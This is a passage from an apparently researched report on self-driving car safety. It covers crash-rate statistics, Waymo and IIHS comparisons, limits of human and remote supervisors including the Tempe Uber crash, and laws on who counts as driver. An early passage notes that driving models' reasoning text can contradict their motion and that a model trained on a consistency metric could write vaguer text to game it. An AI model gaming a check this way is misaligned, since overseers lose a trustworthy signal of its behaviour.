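The third use is as a safety performance indicator, a measurement that warns of possible trouble. Aurora includes monitoring such indicators among the claims in its safety case and gives hard braking as an example. One hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rise in the rate is a reason to investigate.

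A company could track the consistency between text and motion in the same way. Suppose its cars contradict their text in 40 of 10,000 crosswalk encounters with one software version and in 80 of 10,000 with the next. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The company would have good reason to pause the update and examine the 80 cases, even if most prove harmless. The comparison is valid only if the company uses the same definition of a mismatch, and similar streets, for both versions.

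Some evidence suggests that such an indicator would detect real problems. Mayumu and colleagues scored each trace on whether it named the right objects and whether the trajectory carried out the maneuver described in the trace. The average trajectory error was 2.28 meters for low-scoring runs and 1.69 meters for the others. Difficult scenes could worsen both the text and the driving, but a warning can be useful without identifying the cause.

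The same paper's definition of faithfulness could mislead a safety case. It counts a model as perfectly faithful if the model's text adds no information about the trajectory for someone who already knows the scene. A model that ignores its own text would also meet this definition. The paper's conclusion that current traces cannot be relied on for safety assurance is a sounder guide than its definition.

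A consistency rate becomes less informative once developers train for it. A model can learn to write vaguer text that is harder to contradict, so the rate improves while the driving stays the same. The company would need to track failures to yield separately.

### How many miles would show that a fleet rarely kills?

The 3/n rule also applies to miles driven. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

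Even a fleet twice as safe as the average would probably fail that test. It would have an average of 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and only a 22 percent chance of having none. After one death, the fleet would need a total of about 395 million miles to pass, and after two, about 525 million.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but this does not settle how its fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers. The company includes fatal crashes in "serious injury or worse" and does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate also covers freeways and rural roads, whereas Waymo compares its crashes with those on city surface streets.

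Companies try to fill this gap by simulating crashes that killed people. Waymo reports that in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Aurora reconstructed fatal truck crashes on its route between Dallas and Houston, and reports that its system would have prevented all 29 in which it took the role of the initiating vehicle. These tests show that the systems avoid many human mistakes, but not how often they would cause deaths in ways that human drivers seldom do.

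### What the crash records show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. According to the update Waymo announced on September 24, 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 percent fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. Because three is a small count, its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 crashes would be a reduction of about 85 percent.

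Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rates from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32 percent, that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

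Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat its calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, used a different method. Its analysts read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that rate was 68 percent lower than for human drivers in the same places and years. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Engadget gives the wrong figure and the wrong period, roughly 65 percent for 2025.

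| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher (small sample) |
| Atlanta | 87% lower | Not included |

Much of the gap arises because the two columns measure different things. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81 percent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The gap is hardest to explain in San Francisco. Waymo's cars may avoid injuries there better than they avoid minor damage, but the later period and Waymo's weighting of neighborhoods could also contribute.

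Waymo acknowledges that its injury rate is lower partly because its cars sometimes travel with nobody aboard, such as between riders or to a depot. Empty trips are unlikely to explain most of the improvement, though, because airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too, and crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent.

Other companies' records are much harder to judge because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS findings, warns that reading crash reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

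People also disagree about which human drivers to compare with. Waymo uses all drivers in an area, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire drivers, but Miller (2026) rejects that conclusion. Such a comparison would be weak in any case, because it would rest on only about three serious Waymo crashes and on Waymo miles driven entirely outside New York.

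### Software that changes during the count

Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). More than half of the 271.3 million miles therefore came in the following nine months, averaging about 3.7 million a week. At that pace, one unchanged version would take well over a year to drive 250 million miles. To gather those miles on a single version, the company would have to withhold safety fixes for that long, which nobody would want.

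More frequent events allow faster tests. The table shows how far a single version would have to drive without an event to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time at 3.7 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 68 weeks |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
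| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 0.34 | 9 million | 2–3 weeks |

Waymo pools the miles driven by different software versions because, it explains, dividing them would weaken the statistics. It relies on its pre-release review to judge each new version, and uses the crash record to check whether that review has been working. This argument is reasonable when updates are gradual. It would be much weaker if a company replaced its planner with a VLA model, because miles driven by the old planner provide little evidence about the new one's mistakes.

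### When a good average hides a bad risk

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, has long argued that a lower average crash rate is not enough if a fleet drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, two involving wheelchair users, and a robotaxi fleet has 18, four involving wheelchair users. The fleet has reduced injury crashes by 82 percent but doubled those involving wheelchair users.

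Rare kinds of misbehavior can also go unnoticed in an average. Engadget lists violations of school-bus rules among the failures of driverless cars. A few such violations would barely change a crash rate over millions of miles, yet they put children at risk when the law requires particular care.

Waymo's developers agree that averages are insufficient. Favarò and colleagues want to use both overall crash rates and judgments about individual events, rather than choose between them. They add that a single event has blocked a release or restricted one already on the road. Waymo also reports reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians (93 percent), cyclists (86 percent) and motorcyclists (82 percent), but its published categories do not separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians.

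The pedestrian figure is also the closest public evidence for the crosswalk claim. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but it does not measure how often they yield. If a car drives through a crosswalk and a pedestrian jumps back unhurt, the injury count stays the same. Waymo's criteria call for success rates on the traffic rules it prioritizes, but the company has not published a rate for yielding at crosswalks.

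## What can human supervisors be expected to catch?

A human supervisor can be expected to catch a mistake that develops over several seconds and is obvious to someone watching the road. Supervisors are much less reliable against a sudden swerve, or a failure that occurs once in months of uneventful driving. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people miss more when there is rarely anything to detect, and some drivers crash while looking straight at the hazard. Remote staff are limited in another way, because they usually get involved only when the vehicle requests help.

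### Who is watching, and with how much time?

| Role | What the person sees | Time to respond | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using driver assistance (Level 2) | The road and the dashboard | Often a few seconds, without any warning | Steer, brake, switch the system off |
| Test driver | The road and a test display | The same | The same, and report faults |
| Person who must take over on request (Level 3) | Possibly a film or a phone, until the request | About ten seconds after a planned request | Resume driving |
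| Remote assistant | Camera images and a question from the vehicle | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | Answer, or suggest a path |

Driver assistance systems give drivers no warning of many errors because the systems have not detected them. Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi (2025) reported that the American carmaker Rivian recalled some of its cars after an incident in which the system misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver failed to maintain control. A test driver has the same view and controls, but works with software that its developers expect to fail.

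A Level 3 system must alert the person when they need to take over driving. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which many countries use to approve such systems, the person generally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The alert helps only with problems that the system detects early enough.

A remote assistant depends even more on the vehicle requesting help. If the hypothetical robotaxi generated "Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" but kept driving, its software might not request help, in which case no one working remotely would know until afterward.

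### Why rare failures are the hardest to catch

The classic experiment on vigilance grew out of concern that wartime radar operators were missing signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one small step per second around a blank dial. The pointer made a double step twelve times every half hour, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

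People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even in short tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. The volunteers knew what they were looking for, whereas a driving supervisor doesn't know what form the next failure will take.

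Better software can therefore make supervisors worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an early system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its supervisor catches 99 percent of them. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. A new version makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its supervisor has grown used to rarely seeing one and catches only 90 percent. One mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles, so the supervised car is no safer.

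Human supervisors can watch the road and still fail to respond to a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Still, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. The researchers attribute these crashes to the drivers' expectations, which kept them from understanding that they had to act on what they saw. A camera that monitors where drivers look would not have flagged them.

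### How long does it take to resume driving?

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 when they were reading. Ten seconds would be enough for most of these drivers, but not for the slowest.

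In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds before reaching an obstacle reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally handled the situation less well. Drivers also need time to steer steadily after taking back control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that this took about 35 to 40 seconds.

All of these times are measured from the moment the system asks the person to take over. Test drivers and people using driver assistance often get no request, so they first have to notice that something is wrong.

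### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and its only operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

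The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was traveling at 44 mph and was about 107 meters away from her. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
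| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay put. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation.

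The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. When it ended, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because it did not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

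The four seconds of wrong predictions probably contributed more to the crash than the delay did. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g. At that limit, the SUV needed about 27 meters to stop and had only about 22. Uber also restricted how quickly braking could increase, so reaching the limit would have taken 1.4 seconds. Even without the delay, braking under these settings would have slowed the SUV by only about 8 mph before impact.

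The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the SUV was moving, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

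NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The two-second figure looks cautious. When the SUV came out of a curve, Herzberg was in plain view 74 meters away. The SUV could stop in about 21 meters with full braking, which left about 2.7 seconds to react.

Uber had reason to expect this kind of inattention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and fired nine of them. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each vehicle, which let it run more vehicles. Its self-driving division had no safety plan and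 no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking, removed the delay, and added a system that alerts operators when they look away.

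In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had limited control over it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker while harming the operator's.

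The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, but she was streaming a show when her job was to watch the road. Blaming her was more defensible than blaming someone who could have done nothing.

The concept better describes who bore the consequences. Uber chose the braking limits, switched off the Volvo's backup, removed the second operator and left the video unwatched. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so a company should plan for it. Yet only the operator faced criminal punishment. Both she and Uber could have prevented Herzberg's death, and her responsibility does not reduce Uber's.

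Asking what an attentive person could have done in the same seat helps show whether a supervisor is serving as a crumple zone. In Tempe, an attentive person could probably have stopped. It is less clear what one could have done in a series of crashes in Texas.

### Avride: sixteen crashes with someone at the wheel

Avride develops self-driving cars that carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, the automated driving system was driving in every crash while a human operator supervised from the driver's seat.

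The agency reviewed the videos and found that cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Avride's account of one of these crashes, in which the car tried to change lanes at 7 mph while a heavy truck was coming straight ahead in the next lane.

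Low speed doesn't always give the supervisor much time. If two vehicles are a meter apart and one drifts toward the other at half a meter per second, they touch after two seconds. The supervisor may need most of that time to recognize that the car isn't just adjusting its position.

In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. It stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that sudden sideways maneuvers could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively", whether or not the turn signal was on. Avride had already restricted these maneuvers through updates between January and April. It was also adding a collision warning for operators, which suggests it had concluded that watching the road was not enough.

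But the recall covers only sideways maneuvers. A stopped vehicle straight ahead is usually visible for longer, so an attentive operator should have a better chance of braking for it. NHTSA has not published the videos, and it isn't clear how much warning the operators had in those crashes.

Avride told The Autopian that most of the crashes happened at low speed, that other road users triggered many of them, and that they had become less frequent per mile (*This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*). The company would not say whether its operators could have prevented the crashes.

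Crash records cannot show how useful supervisors are, because they omit the crashes that supervisors prevent. In an NHTSA presentation, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) classified reported ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The yearly percentages imply that about 400 crashes of cars and other light vehicles occurred with a safety driver aboard, and that the ADS was still driving at impact in about two-thirds of them. In many, another vehicle hit the test car, and the safety driver may have had no way to avoid it. But in eight of ten sideswipes in which the test car hit the other vehicle, the safety driver had deliberately taken over before impact. Those drivers noticed something, but either they noticed it too late or the takeover itself contributed to the crash.

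### Remote assistance in practice

Each remote assistant handles many vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. They work in the United States and the Philippines. Waymo put the typical one-way communication delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad.

At 25 mph, a car travels almost three meters in 250 milliseconds. A delay that long matters a great deal to someone steering remotely, but hardly at all to someone answering a query from a stopped car. Remote driving has its own risks. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla filed a crash report with NHTSA that was formally classified as a remote operator collision.

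One assistant for every 43 cars works only while few cars need help at once. If 1 percent of 3,000 cars are asking for help, 70 people can easily handle the 30 requests. If a shared problem raises this to 10 percent, the same 70 people have 300 requests to handle. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power outage disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told the Senate that requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff and that its cars contributed to gridlock. A federal advisory committee had warned of this kind of failure a year earlier. Waymo had planned for individual broken signals, but not for an outage across part of a city.

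Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that in emergencies remote staff need authority, training, a good picture of the scene and the technical means to act on it. Even then, a firefighter in bulky gloves may be unable to use a phone, and may not hear a voice from the car's speakers over the noise.

Remote assistants can also give the wrong answer. According to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo in Austin asked a remote assistant in January 2026 whether a school bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the stopped bus. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that this was one of a series of school bus violations and that NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's software fix worked.

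Fatigue and divided attention could make such errors more common, though companies publish little about how often they occur. A House bill released in May 2026 would count the time remote staff spend monitoring driverless trucks toward the legal limit on driving hours, according to FreightWaves. The vigilance experiments provide good reason to limit monitoring time.

### Would it help to show supervisors the reasoning?

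A supervisor could in principle learn what the car is about to do by reading its reasoning trace on a screen, but would have to look away from the road to do so. At about 240 words a minute, Alpamayo's 11-word sentence about nudging left past the construction cones takes nearly three seconds to read. In an emergency like the one in Tempe, that would use up the time the supervisor had to react.

Short spoken messages avoid some of this problem. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested them on 64 people in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or neither. People who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more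 negative feelings, possibly because it was too much to take in.

Those messages were accurate, whereas annotators in *Drive the Thoughts* judged a third of Alpamayo 1.5's traces unreliable. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated rides with correct or faulty explanations. People rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. Sensible text could also make bad driving look competent, which is the greater danger for a supervisor, but the study did not test that.

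Explanations can also reassure people without making them better supervisors. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Omeiza and colleagues gave 39 people in a simulator either vague or specific spoken explanations. Both made them feel safer to a similar degree, but only the specific explanations affected their desire to take over. A car that announces "Stopping for traffic" might therefore reassure its supervisor as much as one that names the vehicle it has detected, while giving the supervisor much less to check against the road.

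Information about the system's limits may be more useful than its reasons. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), some drivers in a snowy simulation were shown how confident the car was in its own ability to drive. They trusted the car less than the other drivers did and took over faster when needed, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Such a display depends on the system being unsure when it is likely to fail, but Avride's recall report describes software that could make inaccurate sideways maneuvers "with high confidence".

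None of these four experiments used a model whose text contradicted its motion, so they do not show whether a supervisor would notice a mismatch. The Tempe record suggests that displaying the software's predictions could falsely reassure a supervisor. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the display would have shown a bicycle traveling along the next lane, which sounds harmless. The rapid changes between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle" were a better warning than any single entry, but the operator would have had to be watching the screen to see them. An audible alarm for unstable or contradictory output would suit a test driver better than text, as long as it did not sound so often that drivers learned to ignore it.

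Remote assistants can make better use of a trace because they often have time to read it while the car waits. They could learn from it that a car has stopped for an object it cannot identify, without searching several camera views. The trace could also mislead them. An assistant who reads "The school bus signals are off" before looking at the video may be more likely to agree, so it would be safer to show the video first and the model's interpretation only after the assistant has answered.

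## Who is the driver in law when no person is driving?

Who counts as the driver depends on the place and often on the legal purpose. For traffic violations, Arizona treats the automated driving system as the driver, Texas treats the system's owner as the operator, and California sends a notice to the manufacturer. Britain and Germany divide the human driver's duties among several parties. These rules mostly identify who has to answer for a violation, but they are much less clear about whether anyone deserves blame. The word "stop" in a reasoning trace is poor evidence of what a company knew or intended.

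### What the label does

When a person drives, the law uses the word "driver" for at least four purposes. The driver gets the ticket for running a red light and may face criminal charges if someone dies because of reckless driving. The driver needs a license, which the state can take away. The driver owes other people a duty of care, which means driving as a reasonably careful person would, and may have to pay for harm caused by failing to do so.

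As long as one person sat behind the wheel, nobody had to ask whether these four things belong together. In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and found no one to cite. According to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), the police department could only tell Waymo about the error.

A company can receive a ticket in a driver's place, but it can't go to prison. Suspending a robotaxi permit can stop thousands of cars at once, whereas suspending a person's license removes only one driver. Penalty points also make little sense for a fleet. Waymo's cars drive 3.7 million miles a week, about as far as 275 average Americans drive in a year. Even an excellent fleet would soon collect more points than any individual driver is allowed, so a regulator has to look at violations per mile and whether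 the same error keeps recurring.

### The candidates

The passenger is the weakest candidate for a robotaxi's legal driver. Passengers can't control how the car drives, though they choose to put it on the road, and Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Making passengers responsible would also defeat much of the purpose of a car that can take a drunk or blind person home.

A license plate identifies a car's owner, and many places already send parking fines to owners. A robotaxi's owner is usually a company. Holding the owner responsible is less fair to somebody who buys a car for private use and can't inspect or change its software. California's rules show how much control a manufacturer can keep after the sale. Under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations for commercial service, the manufacturer must not let a customer's automated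 driving system run on public roads until the car has the latest released updates.

A remote worker is a person who may have contributed to the mistake, like the Waymo assistant who wrongly answered that a school bus did not have its signals on. But each Waymo assistant covers dozens of cars and usually gets involved only when a car's software requests help, so treating assistants as drivers would make them responsible for maneuvers they never saw. That would be another example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Someone who steers and brakes remotely has a much better claim to be the driver.

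The company that runs the fleet decides where the cars go, maintains them, and can call them back in a storm. The maker of the driving system can correct a dangerous behavior in every car, and knows the most about what the software can and can't do. These are often the same company, but in Dallas, Hyundai builds the cars, Avride supplies the driving software, and passengers order the cars through Uber. California's statute would count Avride as the manufacturer in such an arrangement, because it defines the manufacturer of a converted vehicle as whoever installed the autonomous technology.

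Naming the system itself as the driver requires the least rewriting of existing traffic law, since "the driver shall yield" then applies to whatever is driving. However, software has no money and is not deterred by punishment, so a law that calls it the driver still has to name someone to receive the ticket.

Smith prefers to call the company the driver. In his view, a company operates its vehicles through machine agents, such as the driving system, and human agents, such as remote assistants. The practical advantage is that the company can't escape responsibility by showing that a remote assistant, rather than the software, made the mistake. This approach works best for a company like Waymo that does nearly everything itself. In Dallas, somebody would still have to decide which company is the driver.

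### The American labels

The best-known American ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. NHTSA (2016) told Google, which was designing a car without a steering wheel or pedals, that it would interpret "driver" as the car's self-driving system, since that was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The agency did this because federal rules define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in Google's car would fit that description.

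The interpretation applied only to federal vehicle safety standards, not to tickets, criminal charges or compensation. It covered only the design Google had described, and NHTSA reserved the right to withdraw it. It also left some of Google's problems with those standards unsolved. One standard required a foot control for the brakes, and NHTSA noted that the self-driving system has no feet. Another required warning lights to be visible to the driver, but NHTSA had no test for what is visible to a computer.

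States have written most of the rules on those subjects. Arizona's 2021 statute makes the automated driving system the driver for checking compliance with traffic law. A company that wants to run cars without a human driver must acknowledge that the vehicle's owner may receive a citation. In 2017, Texas instead made the owner of the driving system the operator, "solely" for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. Texas law also deems the system to be licensed.

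Arizona and Texas reach nearly the same result for a robotaxi company that owns both its cars and its software. The results could differ for a private car. The citation would go to the customer who owns the vehicle in Arizona, but in Texas it would depend on who owns the driving system, and a customer who has bought the car may have only a license to use its software. Texas courts may have to decide who owns the system if Tesla lets customers' cars drive unsupervised.

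Calling the system a driver also affects which government makes the rules. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. NHTSA's letter treats an automated driving system as both an item of vehicle equipment and the driver. A state that sets a driving test for the software might see itself as licensing a driver, while the manufacturer might argue that the state is regulating vehicle design, which federal standards can prevent. Smith warns that proposals in Congress to limit state power could produce years of litigation over this boundary. He wants states to keep their power to order unsafe drivers, "human or otherwise", off the road.

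### California's notices

California also defines "operator", but the definition works badly for robotaxis. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a robotaxi, that is presumably the company, since "person" in the state's Vehicle Code includes corporations. But the definition could also cover a passenger who presses a "start ride" button, which the legislators surely didn't intend.

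AB 1777 avoids the problem by having police deal with the manufacturer. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a car break a traffic law while its autonomous technology is engaged may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice must identify the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the license plate. The manufacturer must then give the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, unless the department sets another deadline. The statute gives police the power to issue these notices, not the DMV, as Speedway Media reported.

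A notice is therefore closer to a formal complaint than to a speeding ticket. The section that creates it sets no fine. Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute that the violation happened. The DMV reviews the incident after receiving the notice, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. It can also demand more information, and it has grounds to suspend a company's permit if the company doesn't answer.

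The California DMV addresses the manufacturer because, according to its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, the manufacturer is the one responsible for correcting the behavior. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new regulations, adds the term "end user" for people who own or lease an autonomous vehicle but did not make its driving system, so that the manufacturer's duties do not fall on them by accident.

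Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations would let the DMV act on patterns. The DMV can limit a fleet's size and the hours, roads or weather in which it operates. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A record based on notices will have gaps, because an officer has to see the violation. Depending on their permit, manufacturers may also have to report breaches of traffic law themselves, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

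California also requires a manufacturer seeking a deployment permit to certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, except when breaking them is necessary for safety. Because the certification is about the design, one failure to yield does not prove it false, but repeated failures at the same kind of crosswalk would be much stronger evidence against it.

### A federal bill for trucks

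Congress came close to assigning the driver's duties nationally in 2026, though only for trucks and other commercial vehicles in interstate commerce. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transportation bill, would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck the duties a human driver would have while driving. The bill also includes a rule of construction, an instruction to courts on how to read the law. Under that rule, according to FreightWaves, nothing in the section would create a right to sue, change strict liability (liability without proof of fault), or affect defenses such as the victim's own negligence.

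The two provisions can both apply, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a driverless truck fails to slow down for a stopped school bus. The bill would stop the manufacturer from arguing that no one had the duty to slow down. An injured child's family would still need grounds in existing law to sue the manufacturer, and would have to prove whatever that law requires. The manufacturer could use the same defenses as before.

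The bill would also require remote staff and onboard backup drivers who perform the driving task to hold commercial driver's licenses and to be in the United States or one of its territories. A truck could therefore have both a manufacturer with a driver's duties and a remote worker with a driver's license. That is reasonable if the worker sometimes steers, but after a crash each would have an incentive to argue that the other was driving.

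None of this is law. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22, 2026, but the full House has not voted on it. The headline of Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) wrongly describes the committee vote as passage by the House. Current highway funding expires on December 11, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass a temporary extension and leave the long-term bill to the Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027.

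The Congress that convenes in 2027 might start from the BUILD Act or from nothing. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat who is likely to chair the committee, wants to start from the bill. Davis opposes this, mainly because of the bill's approach to transportation funding, not driverless trucks. Even if the bill passes unchanged, it will not cover robotaxis. A different House committee handles car safety, and its leading proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, has not become law either.

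### Britain, Germany and China

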